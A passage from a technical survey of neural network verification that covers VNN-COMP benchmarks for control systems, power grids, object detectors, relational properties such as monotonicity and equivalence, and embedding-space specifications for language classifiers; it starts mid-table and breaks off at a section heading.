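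| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 30 | 2 s | 22 s | 33 s | 8 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | – | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | unknown | – | – | unknown |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 500 | smaller set only | unknown | – | – |

(The cruise-control problem is separate from the nonlinear one at VNN-COMP, which the next section covers.)

The immrax results are for a slightly different problem, because immrax assumes that the controller reacts continuously. In the benchmarks, the controller chooses an action and holds it until the next control step. This difference changes the result for the single pendulum. The other three tools proved that the pendulum gets within the required angle in time, but with continuous control it gets there too late. For attitude control, the report marks immrax's result as a violation in its table but describes a proof in its text.

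The remaining benchmark, VerticalCAS, is related to ACAS Xu and tells pilots to climb or descend. The pilot may choose among several accelerations at each step. The specification requires safety for every sequence of choices, but the tools simplified this by fixing the choice. When the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved the property for two of the four initial climb rates and refuted it for the other two. With the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest together, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved it for only one.

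#### Dimension and the initial set

The airplane and the quadrotor both have 12 state variables, but three tools refuted the airplane's specification in less than seven seconds each. They needed only one trajectory that leaves the safe region, and JuliaReach found one within seven control steps by starting from the highest allowed value of each variable. Tools still have to bound numerical error along such a trajectory, but the set of states they follow is tiny.

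A proof of the quadrotor's specification must cover the whole initial set, in which six of the variables each range from −0.4 to 0.4. CROWN-Reach split this set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour, while CORA took 33 seconds, so the method for representing sets can matter as much as the number of dimensions. JuliaReach succeeded only after shrinking each of the six ranges to a hundredth of its width, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume.

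Training also affects how finely a tool has to cut the initial set. The two navigation controllers have the same architecture and specification, but the developers trained the standard one on single points and the robust one on sets of states. CROWN-Reach needed 640 pieces for the standard controller and 25 for the robust one. CORA verified the robust controller about 180 times faster than the standard one.

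#### The two hardest benchmarks

In the cart-and-pole benchmark, the controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, which makes 500 steps. An overestimate of 5% per step would compound to a factor of about 40 billion. The specification is also strict, requiring the cart's position and the pole's angle and angular velocity to stay within 0.001 of zero after eight seconds. CORA verified this only after each initial range was reduced to 40% of its width, which left about 2.6% of the initial set's volume. CROWN-Reach returned "unknown" for an instance called "Balancing", which is apparently the same problem. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the frequent control steps make the computed sets too large.

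No tool verified the docking benchmark for the full initial set, although it has only four state variables and linear equations of motion. The specification limits the spacecraft's speed according to its distance from the target:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance.

Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinearity of this condition, since speed and distance both involve square roots. But JuliaReach proved the same condition over half the range of initial velocities, so nonlinearity can't be the only obstacle.

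Another likely reason is the small margin between the spacecraft's initial speed and the speed limit. At the nearest corner of the initial set, both position coordinates are 70 and both velocity components can be 0.28. The speed is then 0.396 and the limit is 0.403, so the spacecraft can start within 2% of the limit. Halving the velocities lowers the highest initial speed to 0.198, which makes the margin almost 30 times as large.

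## Power grids and object detectors: properties with arithmetic and logical structure

Most of the output conditions so far compare one output with another or with a fixed limit. The exception was the docking specification, whose speed limit depends on distance, and both quantities contain square roots. Conditions on a power grid involve sines and products, and an object detector may have hundreds of ways to satisfy its specification. Verifiers designed for linear conditions need extra steps to handle either kind of specification.

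### Adding up handwritten digits

Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, studied a system that reads several handwritten digits and adds them up, as accounting software might. For each image x, a classifier uses softmax to give each possible digit j a probability P(j|x). For N images of the digits i₁ to i_N, the specification limits the expected error in the total:

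Σ |(j₁ − i₁) + … + (j_N − i_N)| · P(j₁|x₁) · … · P(j_N|x_N) ≤ 1,

where the outer sum runs over every possible reading j₁, …, j_N. Suppose the images show a 3 and a 5. If the classifier is certain of the 5 but sees a 10% chance that the 3 is an 8, the expected error is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which the specification allows.

Qin and colleagues used the same 15,880-parameter network for two, three and four digits. They measured the share of test examples for which they could prove the specification, and the share for which a gradient attack found no counterexample. The true share lies between the two, so the proof method misses at most the difference.

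| Digits added | Gap at radius 2/255 | Gap at radius 6/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points | 19.9 points |
| 3 | 14.1 points | 49.7 points |
| 4 | 26.1 points | 51.8 points |

(The paper's main text gives smaller gaps for two digits, under 1.5 points and about 13 points, and doesn't explain the difference.) At the larger radius, the gap levels off because the share of provable examples is already close to zero.

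Qin and colleagues suspect that the products of probabilities make the relaxation loose. For example, when p and q are between 0 and 1, the tightest linear upper bounds on pq are p and q. If both are ½, the bound is ½ but the product is ¼, an error of 0.25. With three factors of ½, the bound is still ½ but the product is ⅛, an error of 0.375. With four, the product is 1/16 and the error is 0.4375. The number of products also grows, from 100 for two digits to 10,000 for four. When a tool bounds each term of a sum separately, the errors add up, because it assumes the worst case for every term even if no single set of images produces all those worst cases.

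The gap may also widen partly because more digits mean more chances of error, while the limit on the total apparently stayed the same. Even without perturbation, the share of examples that met the specification fell from 72.6% with two digits to 53.3% with four. Many of the examples that still met it probably did so by smaller margins.

A nonlinear condition without such products can be much easier to handle. Qin and colleagues also tested a network that classifies small colour photographs and has 860,000 parameters, 54 times as many as the digit network. Their specification assigns larger distances to worse mistakes. Confusing a cat with a dog counts as 0.13, and confusing it with a truck counts as 0.28. The expected distance must be at most 0.23.

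Softmax makes this condition a fraction, but its denominator is always positive, so they could multiply it out. With y_j as the score for class j and d_j as its distance from the true class, the condition becomes:

Σ e^(y_j) · (d_j − 0.23) ≤ 0.

Each exponential depends on only one score, and the relaxation replaces it with the area between the curve and a straight line joining its ends. The gap stayed below 0.9 points up to a radius of 6/255. The two networks also differ in their training and images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the condition, but the larger network didn't make the bounds loose.

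Their smallest network had 120 parameters and predicted the motion of a pendulum with friction. The specification requires that the pendulum's energy not increase from one step to the next. Energy depends on the square of the speed, and a straight-line upper bound on a square over a range of width w is up to w²/4 too high, so the error grows quickly as the region gets larger. At a radius of 0.02, Qin and colleagues proved the specification for 70% of the test points, while a check on a fine grid showed that it held for 74%. At a radius of 0.06, the gap between the two results was 22 percentage points.

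### Moving the property into the network

Qin and colleagues wrote a separate relaxation for each kind of condition. Another approach is to add the condition's arithmetic to the network as extra layers, so that an ordinary verifier only has to check whether the new output stays within a fixed limit.

LinearizeNN, the aircraft-taxiing benchmark from the previous section, does this with linear arithmetic. For a controller f, its specification is:

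Ax + b + L ≤ f(x) ≤ Ax + b + U.

The permitted range depends on the input x, and version 1.0 of VNN-LIB could not express that dependence. The benchmark therefore adds a connection that carries x past the network to its output, where a linear layer combines x with f(x).

Linear layers need no relaxation, so this adds little work for a tool that uses linear bounds. It also lets the tool track how f(x) and Ax + b vary together, so the part they share cancels instead of widening the bounds.

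Even linear arithmetic can slow verification if a tool encodes it badly. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) describes software that translates specifications from a high-level language into queries for existing verifiers. The paper uses it to state the ten ACAS Xu properties in ordinary units such as feet. The networks expect scaled inputs, so the software built the scaling into the networks. The verifier PyRAT had proved six of the ten properties with already scaled inputs, but with the scaling built in, it proved two of those six and timed out on the other four.

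Scaling only subtracts one constant and divides by another, and the first layer's weights could absorb both steps without adding a neuron. The software instead inserted separate operations for individual inputs, but verifiers are designed to work on large arrays. Alberti and colleagues attribute the extra time to this mismatch. Another tool, the Python version of Marabou, reported counterexamples to three true properties once the scaling was built in, so a translation can also expose errors in a verifier.

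### Power-flow equations

The ml4acopf benchmark adds nonlinear arithmetic. Grid operators regularly solve the AC optimal power flow problem to find the cheapest generator settings that meet demand without overloading the grid. A neural network can predict the solution quickly, but its prediction may break the laws of physics or exceed the limits of the equipment.

The specifications set a maximum for four kinds of violation:

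- the power entering each point of the grid must match the power leaving it;
- the flow on each line must stay within the line's limits;
- each generator must stay within its range;
- each voltage must stay within its range.

The last two only compare predicted values with limits. The first two require the power flows. On a simple line between points i and j, the power leaving i is:

g·Vᵢ² − VᵢVⱼ(g cos θ + b sin θ),

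where Vᵢ and Vⱼ are the voltages, θ is the difference between their phase angles, and g and b are properties of the line. This formula contains a square, products, a sine and a cosine.

Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB had no sines or cosines, so the benchmark's creators, from the Georgia Institute of Technology and Los Alamos National Laboratory, built the whole calculation into the network. The first part predicts the settings using only ReLUs and linear layers, and the second part computes the violations. The benchmark's networks have between 4,000 and 680,000 parameters, some of which come from the specification. The parameter count is also a poor measure of the second part's difficulty, because each sine adds a curve to relax without adding a parameter.

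Checking the power balance is also hard because the quantities should almost cancel. Suppose that at one point in the grid a generator supplies between 0.95 and 1.05 units, local demand is between 0.58 and 0.62, and between 0.35 and 0.45 flows out along a line. If the tool treats the three ranges separately, it can only establish that the mismatch is at most 0.12 in either direction, even if the true values always move together and cancel exactly. Linear bounds keep some of the relationship between the quantities, but each relaxed curve loses part of it.

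The next table compares the results that Ladner and colleagues report on the two benchmarks from VNN-COMP 2026. The ml4acopf benchmark has 69 instances, with time limits that average ten minutes.

| Tool | LinearizeNN: verified | LinearizeNN: falsified | ml4acopf: verified | ml4acopf: falsified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 59 | 1 | 62 | 6 |
| Vibecheck | 59 | 1 | 60 | 6 |
| NeuralSAT | 59 | 1 | 45 | 3 |
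| PyRAT | 59 | 1 | 34 | 6 |
| NNV | 59 | 1 | 16 | 3 |
| n2v | 53 | 1 | 13 | 3 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 1 | 17 | 0 |

On ml4acopf, the top four tools solved 68, 66, 48 and 40 instances. The curved functions probably explain part of the difference between the benchmarks, but input splitting is also far less practical on ml4acopf, which has 22 to 402 inputs, compared with four for LinearizeNN.

### Splitting a curve

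Unlike an unstable ReLU, a curve still has error after a split. For z² with z between −1 and 1, the upper line is at 1, so the error at z = 0 is 1. Two equal pieces reduce the largest error to ¼, four pieces to 1/16, and n pieces to 1/n². If everything else is exact, a margin of 0.01 takes about ten pieces and a margin of 0.0001 takes about a hundred. With several curves in the same formula, the tool may need to combine their splits, which multiplies the numbers of pieces together.

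*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents GenBaB, a method that chooses which quantity to split and where. GenBaB is now part of α,β-CROWN.

GenBaB looks for the split point that leaves the smallest total area between the upper and lower lines on the two pieces. The midpoint is often a poor choice, for instance when a function is almost straight over one half of its range and bends sharply in the other. GenBaB computes good split points for many possible ranges in advance and stores them in a table, which took 112 seconds for a network with sine functions. The verifier can then reuse the table for every instance on that network.

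GenBaB chooses which quantity to split by estimating how much each split would improve the final bound. Recomputing the bound for every candidate would take too long, so GenBaB stores linear bounds on each neuron in terms of the network's inputs during the first pass. For each candidate, it updates only the relaxations that the split affects, then uses the stored bounds to relate the result directly to the inputs. The estimate covers every function that uses the quantity, which is useful when one voltage appears in a square and in several products.

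Shi and colleagues tested the two choices on an image classifier with four layers of 100 neurons and sine activations. They used 100 images that plain CROWN could not verify and a gradient attack could not refute.

| Method | Images verified |
|---|---|
| Trained linear bounds, no splitting | 4 |
| Splitting at midpoints, with an older rule for choosing neurons | 9 |
| Splitting at midpoints, with GenBaB's estimate | 56 |
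| GenBaB's estimate and precomputed split points | 60 |

Choosing the right neuron mattered far more here than choosing the right point.

The results on the 2023 version of ml4acopf are less dramatic. An attack refuted one of the 23 instances, which left 22 to prove. α,β-CROWN proved 16 without splitting and all 22 with GenBaB. When it split only ReLUs, it proved 18 with its usual rule for choosing neurons and 21 with GenBaB's estimate. Splitting the curved functions as well therefore added only one proof. In most of these instances, the tool could make up for the error in the curved functions by tightening the ReLUs that feed into them.

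Verifiers can also help during training. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) uses fast CROWN bounds to reduce a power-flow network's worst violations as it trains, and leaves the slower splitting for the final check.

### One surviving box among many

Power-flow specifications can contain thousands of limits, but they are joined by "and", so a tool can prove them one at a time. Specifications for object detectors involve the harder case from the first section, an "or" whose conditions may each hold on only part of the region.

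Suppose a detector has two candidate boxes around a car, and each box counts as a detection if its score is positive. As x runs from −1 to 1, the scores are 0.2 + x and 0.2 − x. At least one score is always 0.2 or higher, so the car is always detected. But each score falls to −0.8 at one end of the range, so a verifier cannot prove this by checking the boxes one at a time.

A tool can split the range at zero and use a different box on each side. It can also avoid the split here by considering both scores together, since they always add up to 0.4 and so can't both be negative. This second method may fail when the scores are nonlinear or their bounds are loose.

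An "or" in a property can be encoded as part of the network. "At least one of a and b is positive" means that the larger of the two is positive, and the larger is b + ReLU(a − b). This ReLU is unstable whenever a is larger at some points in the input region and b is larger at others, so the "or" gives the verifier another neuron to split.

The YOLO benchmark at VNN-COMP 2026 uses an object detector from the YOLO family, with a much smaller network than the original. The detector divides an image into a 13-by-13 grid and predicts five boxes per cell, or 845 in total. The specification holds if, for every permitted perturbation, at least one box still detects the same object with enough confidence.

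A counterexample has to make every box fail at once. A box can fail because its confidence is too low or because any one of the wrong classes scores higher than the correct one. The competition's format requires a list of alternatives, each made up of conditions that must all hold. If each box could fail in 20 ways, two boxes would need 400 alternatives and three would need 8,000, unless the network itself combined the conditions.

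α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 instances, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT 64 each, and PyRAT 50. SuperSimple, which doesn't split, proved only eight. No tool found a counterexample. Having many boxes may help here as well as hurt, since the margin is that of the best surviving box. The results don't show how many of the splits were needed to switch between boxes and how many simply tightened the bounds.

Verifying a property that contains an "or" doesn't always require a split. Property 3 of ACAS Xu requires at least one of four advisories to score lower than "clear of conflict", but SuperSimple proved it for many of the networks. If the same advisory scores lower throughout the region, that is enough to prove the property, whatever the other three score.

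### Nonlinear constraints in the specification file

The 2026 competition also included a benchmark on adaptive cruise control with nonlinear constraints. It exists only in VNN-LIB 2.0, which supports nonlinear operations, so its constraints no longer have to be encoded as part of the network. Ladner and colleagues don't describe the individual constraints, but braking shows how a nonlinear one could arise. A car's stopping distance grows with the square of its speed. If it decelerates at 6 metres per second squared, it needs about 33 metres to stop from 20 metres per second and 75 metres from 30. A rule that relates a safe gap to speed therefore describes a curved boundary, which a box of input limits can only approximate.

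Writing the square in the specification instead of the network makes the file easier to read and keeps the square from inflating the network's apparent size, but the verifier still has to relax or split the same curve.

The benchmark has one network and 50 instances, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds. α,β-CROWN solved them all, verifying 34 and falsifying 16. Vibecheck and PyRAT each verified 32 and falsified 17. n2v verified 23 and falsified 16, and NNV verified 18 and falsified only one.

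α,β-CROWN gave an answer for every instance, so these counts imply that it verified at least one that Vibecheck falsified, and likewise for PyRAT. Yet none of the three received a penalty, which can happen under the 2026 rules if a counterexample meets the output condition only to within 0.0001. The network therefore comes so close to violating at least one cruise-control property that rounding could decide whether a tool reports a proof or a counterexample.

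## Properties that compare several runs of a network

A network that predicts how many database records match a search shouldn't predict fewer matches when the search becomes broader. A violation of this rule consists of two searches and their predictions, so a single run can't show one. Specifications of this kind are called relational, whereas all those in the previous sections limit what a network does on one input or along one trajectory.

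### Four relational properties

In each of these definitions, x and x′ can be any two inputs in a region Ω, which may cover everything the network could receive:

- Monotonicity in input i: if xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ and all other inputs are equal, then f(x) ≤ f(x′).
- Global robustness: if |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| ≤ ε for every input j, then |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ.
- Fairness towards similar individuals: if |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| ≤ ε for every unprotected input j, then class(f(x)) = class(f(x′)), whatever the protected inputs are.
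- Equivalence of two networks f and g: |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ δ.

For a network that decides on loans, sex might be a protected input and income an unprotected one. With ε = 0, fairness means that changing only the applicant's sex never changes the decision.

Equivalence matters when engineers retrain a network or quantise it (store its numbers less precisely to save memory). In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) distinguish the version above from top-k equivalence, which compares the two networks' predicted classes instead of their scores.

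Local robustness also compares two inputs, but one of them is a known photograph. The tool can run the network on that photograph once and treat the output as a constant, so only the other run varies.

When both inputs can vary, it is often impossible to require that both runs give the same label. A classifier's scores are tied at the boundary between two classes, and two inputs on opposite sides of it get different labels however close they are. The fairness property above therefore fails for almost any useful classifier if ε is greater than zero. It can hold if ε = 0, for example when the network ignores the protected input. Global robustness avoids the problem by limiting the change in a score instead of requiring the same label. Cordeiro and colleagues mention another solution, confidence-based robustness, which tolerates label changes near the boundary but is more complicated to specify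 and verify.

### Two copies side by side

Most verifiers expect a single network, so the usual method is to build one out of two copies of f. For global robustness, the combined network takes an input x and a shift d, and computes

F(x, d) = f(x + d) − f(x).

The specification becomes −δ ≤ F(x, d) ≤ δ for every x in Ω and every d with entries between −ε and ε, as long as x + d is also in Ω. For monotonicity, d is zero except in input i, where it can be any positive amount, and F must not be negative. For equivalence, f and g both receive x, and the combined network outputs g(x) − f(x).

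For ACAS Xu, each of these combined networks has 600 ReLUs, but the number of free inputs is five for equivalence, six for monotonicity in one input and ten for global robustness. Halving the range of every free input once divides the input space into 32, 64 and 1,024 boxes, respectively.

The larger region can add more difficulty than the extra inputs. In global robustness, ε limits only the distance between the two inputs, and the pair can be anywhere in Ω, so many neurons that are stable near one photograph will be unstable in both copies of the network.

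### Bounding the copies apart and together

A tool can also fail because it does not track how the copies are related. Take the two-neuron network h from the first section, with x and x′ both between −1 and 1 and at most 0.1 apart. The slope of h is never more than 1, so the two outputs differ by at most 0.1. But each output can be anywhere from 0 to 1, so a tool that bounds them separately can only prove that they differ by at most 1, even with exact bounds on each.

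Ordinary linear bounds on the combined network do better, because they keep x and x′ as variables. With the best slopes, they give

h(x′) ≤ 0.75x′ + 0.75 and h(x) ≥ 0.75x + 0.25,

so h(x′) − h(x) ≤ 0.75(x′ − x) + 0.5 ≤ 0.575. Most of this is the 0.5, which is the combined error of the two relaxations. It would remain even if x and x′ had to be equal, in which case the true difference is zero.

The solution is to bound the difference between the two copies of each neuron. Suppose the inputs to the two copies of a ReLU differ by Δ, which lies between l (negative) and u (positive). The outputs then differ by some amount between 0 and Δ, so two straight lines contain it:

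l(u − Δ)/(u − l) ≤ difference in outputs ≤ u(Δ − l)/(u − l).

In h, the constants 0.5 and −0.5 cancel, so Δ = x′ − x for both neurons, with l = −0.1 and u = 0.1. The left-hand ReLU's difference is at most 0.5Δ + 0.05, and the right-hand one's is at least 0.5Δ − 0.05. Subtracting the second bound from the first gives exactly 0.1.

| What the tool bounds | Upper bound on h(x′) − h(x) |
|---|---|
| Each output separately | 1 |
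| The combined network, with linear bounds | 0.575 |
| Differences between neurons, with intervals | 0.2 |
| Differences between neurons, with linear bounds | 0.1 (exact) |

The last two bounds don't depend on the region. If x and x′ range from −10 to 10, the linear bound on the combined network rises to about 9.6, while the bound from the differences stays at 0.1.

### Methods that track differences

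*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes these two lines from a method that Wang, Huang and Zhu published in 2022. RaVeN, from 2024, passes bounds on the differences through the network layer by layer and also uses the bounds on the individual copies. For example, if a ReLU's input is negative in both copies, both outputs are zero and so is their difference.

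Other tools, such as ReluDiff from 2020, compare two different networks on the same input. If both copies share the weights W, a linear layer turns a difference Δ into WΔ. When the second network has different weights W′, the difference becomes W′Δ + (W′ − W)y, where y is the first network's input to the layer, so the tool also needs good bounds on y. Tracking the difference still helps. For example, if the weights are 2 and 2.1 and both networks receive the same y between 0 and 10, the true difference is 0.1y, which is at most 1, but bounding the two products separately gives an upper bound of 21.

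PyRAT uses relational zonotopes, according to Ladner and colleagues. A zonotope describes each quantity as a constant plus multiples of unknowns that lie between −1 and 1. If x is 2 + 3e₁ and x′ is 2 + 3e₁ + 0.1e₂, the shared terms cancel and x′ − x is 0.1e₂, so the tool retains how close the inputs are.

Tracking differences doesn't settle every relational property. To prove that h never decreases, a tool has to show that h(x′) − h(x) is at least zero whenever x′ ≥ x. Each ReLU's difference then lies between 0 and x′ − x. As far as these ranges show, the left-hand ReLU might not change while the right-hand one rises by the full amount, which would make h fall. The tool has to consider the states of the neurons:

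- If x′ is at most 0.5, the right-hand ReLU is zero in both copies, so h can't fall.
- If x is at least −0.5, the left-hand ReLU rises by the full x′ − x, and the right-hand one can't rise by more.
- Otherwise x is below −0.5 and x′ is above 0.5, so h rises from 0 to 1.

The bound also has to be exact, because x′ may equal x. The margin of a monotonicity property is therefore at most zero, unless the specification requires a gap between the two inputs or allows a small decrease in the output.

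### Splitting on differences

RaVeN does not split the problem into cases, so its result is often inconclusive. Fukuda and colleagues added branch and bound in a tool called SABRE. When the bounds are inconclusive, SABRE picks a neuron and splits the problem into two cases, one where the neuron's input is at least as large in the first copy as in the second, and one where it is at most as large. In the first case Δ ≥ 0, so the difference in outputs lies between 0 and Δ, a tighter range than the two lines allow. A linear programming solver then bounds the final difference in each case.

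SABRE chooses which neuron to split by estimating, from quantities it has already computed, how much each possible split would improve the final bound. It is incomplete, because knowing which copy has the larger input doesn't determine whether either ReLU is active. When verifying that h is monotonic, for example, x′ ≥ x already determines the sign of every difference, so SABRE would have nothing left to split.

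Fukuda and colleagues motivate their method with a tiny network. Splitting on an ordinary neuron bounded the output difference between −0.15 and 0.15, while splitting on a difference narrowed the range to between −0.067 and 0.15. The example is less convincing than it looks, because global robustness limits the difference in both directions and the upper bound stayed at 0.15.

Their experiments, which tested global robustness on 817 instances, are better evidence. Time limits ranged from seven minutes for ACAS Xu to two hours for the hardest image problems. The last three columns count only instances that RaVeN left unsolved.

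| Networks | Instances | RaVeN | Split on ordinary neurons | Split on differences, chosen at random | SABRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 230 | 42 | 12 | 44 | 67 |
| Digits, fully connected | 156 | 31 | 23 | 44 | 54 |
| Digits, convolutional | 156 | 23 | 6 | 11 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 158 | 10 | 28 | 8 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | 117 | 9 | 24 | 9 | 33 |

SABRE solved 204 instances that RaVeN could not, while splitting on ordinary neurons solved 93. Even random splits on differences solved 116, though they did worse than ordinary splits on the colour photographs and traffic signs. The ordinary splits follow the strategy of RABBit, an earlier relational verifier. Fukuda and colleagues couldn't use RABBit itself because it checks a different property, about a single perturbation applied to many inputs.

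Together, RaVeN and SABRE solved 39% of all instances. They solved 47% of the ACAS Xu instances, while the best tools at VNN-COMP 2026 solved all single-run properties of these networks within two minutes. The tools and margins differ, so the gap doesn't measure how much difficulty the relational form alone adds.

CIFAR-10 was the only set on which ordinary splits did better than SABRE, and the result depended on how far apart the two images could be. With a maximum distance of 1/256, ordinary splits solved 16 instances and SABRE solved 5. With a maximum of 3/256, ordinary splits solved 4 and SABRE solved 8. Fukuda and colleagues suggest that splitting on a difference achieves little when the difference is already small. They also found many more unstable neurons in the CIFAR-10 network than in the other convolutional networks, so each split settled a smaller part of the problem.

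They then varied the share of input values that could change, using 45 instances at each level:

| Share of inputs that can change | Unstable ReLUs (of 2,068) | Solved with ordinary splits | Solved by SABRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 17 | 39 | 41 |
| 25% | 36 | 28 | 40 |
| 50% | 83 | 20 | 35 |
| 100% | 406 | 15 | 24 |

As with local robustness, freeing more inputs makes more neurons unstable and reduces the number of instances solved. The total of 2,068 ReLUs matches the number in two copies of the fully connected digit network.

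For images, these properties are global only in a loose sense, because both images have to lie in a box of radius at most 12/256 around a known one. Only the ACAS Xu instances use regions taken from the system's operating ranges. The results therefore don't show that tools can prove global robustness for every possible image, even on networks with a few thousand neurons.

### What the specification language allows

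Until 2026, the competition's standard language, VNN-LIB 1.0, made relational properties awkward to state because it assumed one network with a single input array and a single output array. Cordeiro and colleagues noted in 2025 that it could not express hyperproperties without special tooling.

To specify a property that compares several runs of a network, people first had to merge copies of the network into a single file. Roy and colleagues object that the merged file is not the network that will run in the finished system. They also object that the file doesn't directly identify its two halves as copies, so a verification tool can't share bounds between them.

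Version 2.0 lets a query declare several networks and relate their inputs and outputs. Leaving out the version line and the limits on the inputs, the search for a place where h decreases could look like this:

```
(declare-network h
  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network h2
  (equal-to h)
  (declare-input U real [1])
  (declare-output V real [1]))
(assert (<= X[0] U[0]))
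(assert (> Y[0] V[0]))
```

The "equal-to" line means that both declarations refer to the same file. Another keyword, "isomorphic-to", marks two networks as having the same structure but possibly different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. Roy and colleagues expect tools to use this information to transfer bounds between networks, which they say would make verification drastically more efficient.

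When networks are quantised, two isomorphic networks may use different number types, but a query can't compare numbers of different types directly. If the outputs have different types, the query's author can declare everything as real numbers, as above, but then the proof may not account for rounding, which is part of what quantisation changes.

The new version also supports networks with several inputs, such as an image and a table of data, and queries that refer to values inside the network. The language still cannot express questions with a "for all" nested inside the search, such as whether a few inputs explain an answer.

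### Two relational ACAS Xu benchmarks

VNN-COMP 2026 included four benchmarks written only in version 2.0, and two of them contain relational properties of ACAS Xu networks. Ladner and colleagues report the results but don't describe the benchmarks. The name of the first, isomorphic ACAS Xu, matches the new keyword, so its properties probably require two networks with the same structure to give similar outputs. It lists 50 networks, five more than the original system has, which suggests that at least some are modified versions. The second, monotonic ACAS Xu, uses 31 networks.

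Each benchmark has 50 instances with an average time limit of about 100 seconds, slightly less than for the ordinary ACAS Xu properties. The totals in the table come from the tools' answers.

| Tool | Ordinary: verified (of 139) | Ordinary: falsified (of 47) | Isomorphic: verified (of 46) | Isomorphic: falsified (of 4) | Monotonic: falsified (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 139 | 47 | 46 | 4 | 50 |
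| PyRAT | 139 | 47 | 40 | 0 | 50 |
| Vibecheck | 139 | 47 | 34 | 4 | 50 |
| CORA | 137 | 47 | 28 | 4 | 47 |
| NNV | 130 | 47 | – | – | 50 |

The first four tools each solved at least 98.9% of the ordinary properties, but on the isomorphic benchmark they solved 100%, 80%, 76% and 64%. They differed mostly in how many proofs they found, although PyRAT also missed all four counterexamples.

This is the competition's closest comparison between single-run and relational properties, but it is loose. If both networks receive the same input, the property still has only five free inputs, and the added difficulty would have to come from the second set of neurons, the different weights or a small margin. Developers may also have had less time to adapt some tools to the new format than to a benchmark that has existed for years.

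The monotonic benchmark shows that a relational property can be easy to settle. All 50 properties are false, and four tools refuted every one. A tool needs to find only one place where the output slopes the wrong way, because two nearby points there form a counterexample. Such places may be common, since the networks' developers presumably trained them to give good advice, not to be monotonic. Because none of the properties are true, the benchmark doesn't measure how hard monotonicity is to prove.

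### Databases and video streaming

The best evidence in the competition on proofs of monotonicity comes from NN4Sys, a benchmark of 11 networks that perform tasks inside computer systems. Two are learned indexes, which predict where a database stores a record. Four estimate cardinality, the number of records that match a search. Five choose the quality of a video stream as the connection changes. The networks have between 33,000 and 37 million parameters and up to 308 inputs.

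Some NN4Sys specifications limit the prediction error over a range of inputs. Others, for the cardinality and video networks, require that a larger input lead to a larger output. NN4Sys also exists in version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, so the network files must contain the comparison between the two runs.

The 194 instances had an average time limit of a little under two minutes. α,β-CROWN verified all of them, Vibecheck 184, PyRAT 163 and NeuralSAT 121. No other tool verified more than 37, and SuperSimple, which doesn't split, verified 26. No tool found a counterexample.

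Ladner and colleagues don't separate the monotonicity instances from the error limits, so we can't tell from the other tools' scores which kind was harder. But α,β-CROWN solved every instance, so it must have proved every monotonicity property in the benchmark. Even the smallest of these networks has more than twice as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, so neither the relational form of the properties nor the larger size of the networks prevented the proofs.

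The original systems are harder to verify than the benchmark. A learned index normally consists of many small networks arranged in a tree, where the first network's prediction determines which one runs next. Verifiers handle this switching poorly or not at all, so the benchmark replaces the tree with one larger network. *NN4SysBench*, the wider collection that the benchmark comes from, also covers networks that control how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Their specifications can span several steps, so the query has to connect more than two runs.

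Monotonicity becomes an ordinary single-run property when one of the two inputs is fixed. Collins Aerospace proposed a benchmark of three networks that predict how long an aircraft component will last. Its monotonicity properties start from a known set of sensor readings and shift them by 5% to 20%. The prediction for the original readings is a constant, so the tool needs only one copy of the network. The benchmark also contains robustness properties and limits on the output. Seven tools solved all 62 instances, verifying 45 and falsifying 17. Two of them, n2v and NNV, did worse on NN4Sys, where n2v verified only 37 of the 194 instances and NNV only 31. The difference can't be explained by the fixed input alone, because the two benchmarks use very different networks.

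## Language classifiers and transformers: specifications in embedding space

A specification can let pixel values, speeds and database keys vary within a range because they are numbers, but sentences have no such range. Changing one letter of "Are you a robot?" produces a typo or a different question, and nothing lies halfway between "robot" and "person". Listing every alternative is also infeasible. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) estimates that there are about 10⁹⁰ possible inputs of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words).

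Language models represent a word or sentence as a list of numbers, called its embedding, and training tends to place similar meanings close together. Verifiers can therefore use a box in the embedding space as the input region. However, very few points in the box are embeddings of real sentences, and there is no general way to turn a point back into text. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this mismatch the embedding gap.

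### From a question to a box

Casadio and colleagues studied two filters that a chatbot might need. One recognises users asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other recognises medical queries. In both, a transformer with 22 million parameters produces the embedding and a small classifier labels it. The verifier checks only the classifier, which has 4,226 parameters, with 30 inputs, 128 ReLUs and two outputs.

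To build a specification from "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?", they first generate variants, for instance by dropping a word, repeating one or changing the word order. They embed the original and the variants, and find the lowest and highest value in each of the 30 dimensions. These limits define the smallest box around the sentences, and the classifier must give every point in it the same label. (They also rotate the axes to fit the data, which makes the box smaller.)

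Such a box is mostly empty. Seven sentences span a shape with at most six dimensions, but the box can extend in all 30 and has about a billion corners.

The safeNLP benchmark, which the same group contributed to VNN-COMP in 2024, uses this method. Ladner and colleagues report that two tools solved all 1,080 instances in 2026, verifying 418 and falsifying 662. The competition's rules capped the average time limit at 20 seconds, so the best tools can solve such instances quickly for a classifier this small, but interpreting the results is harder.

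### Counterexamples that nobody can type

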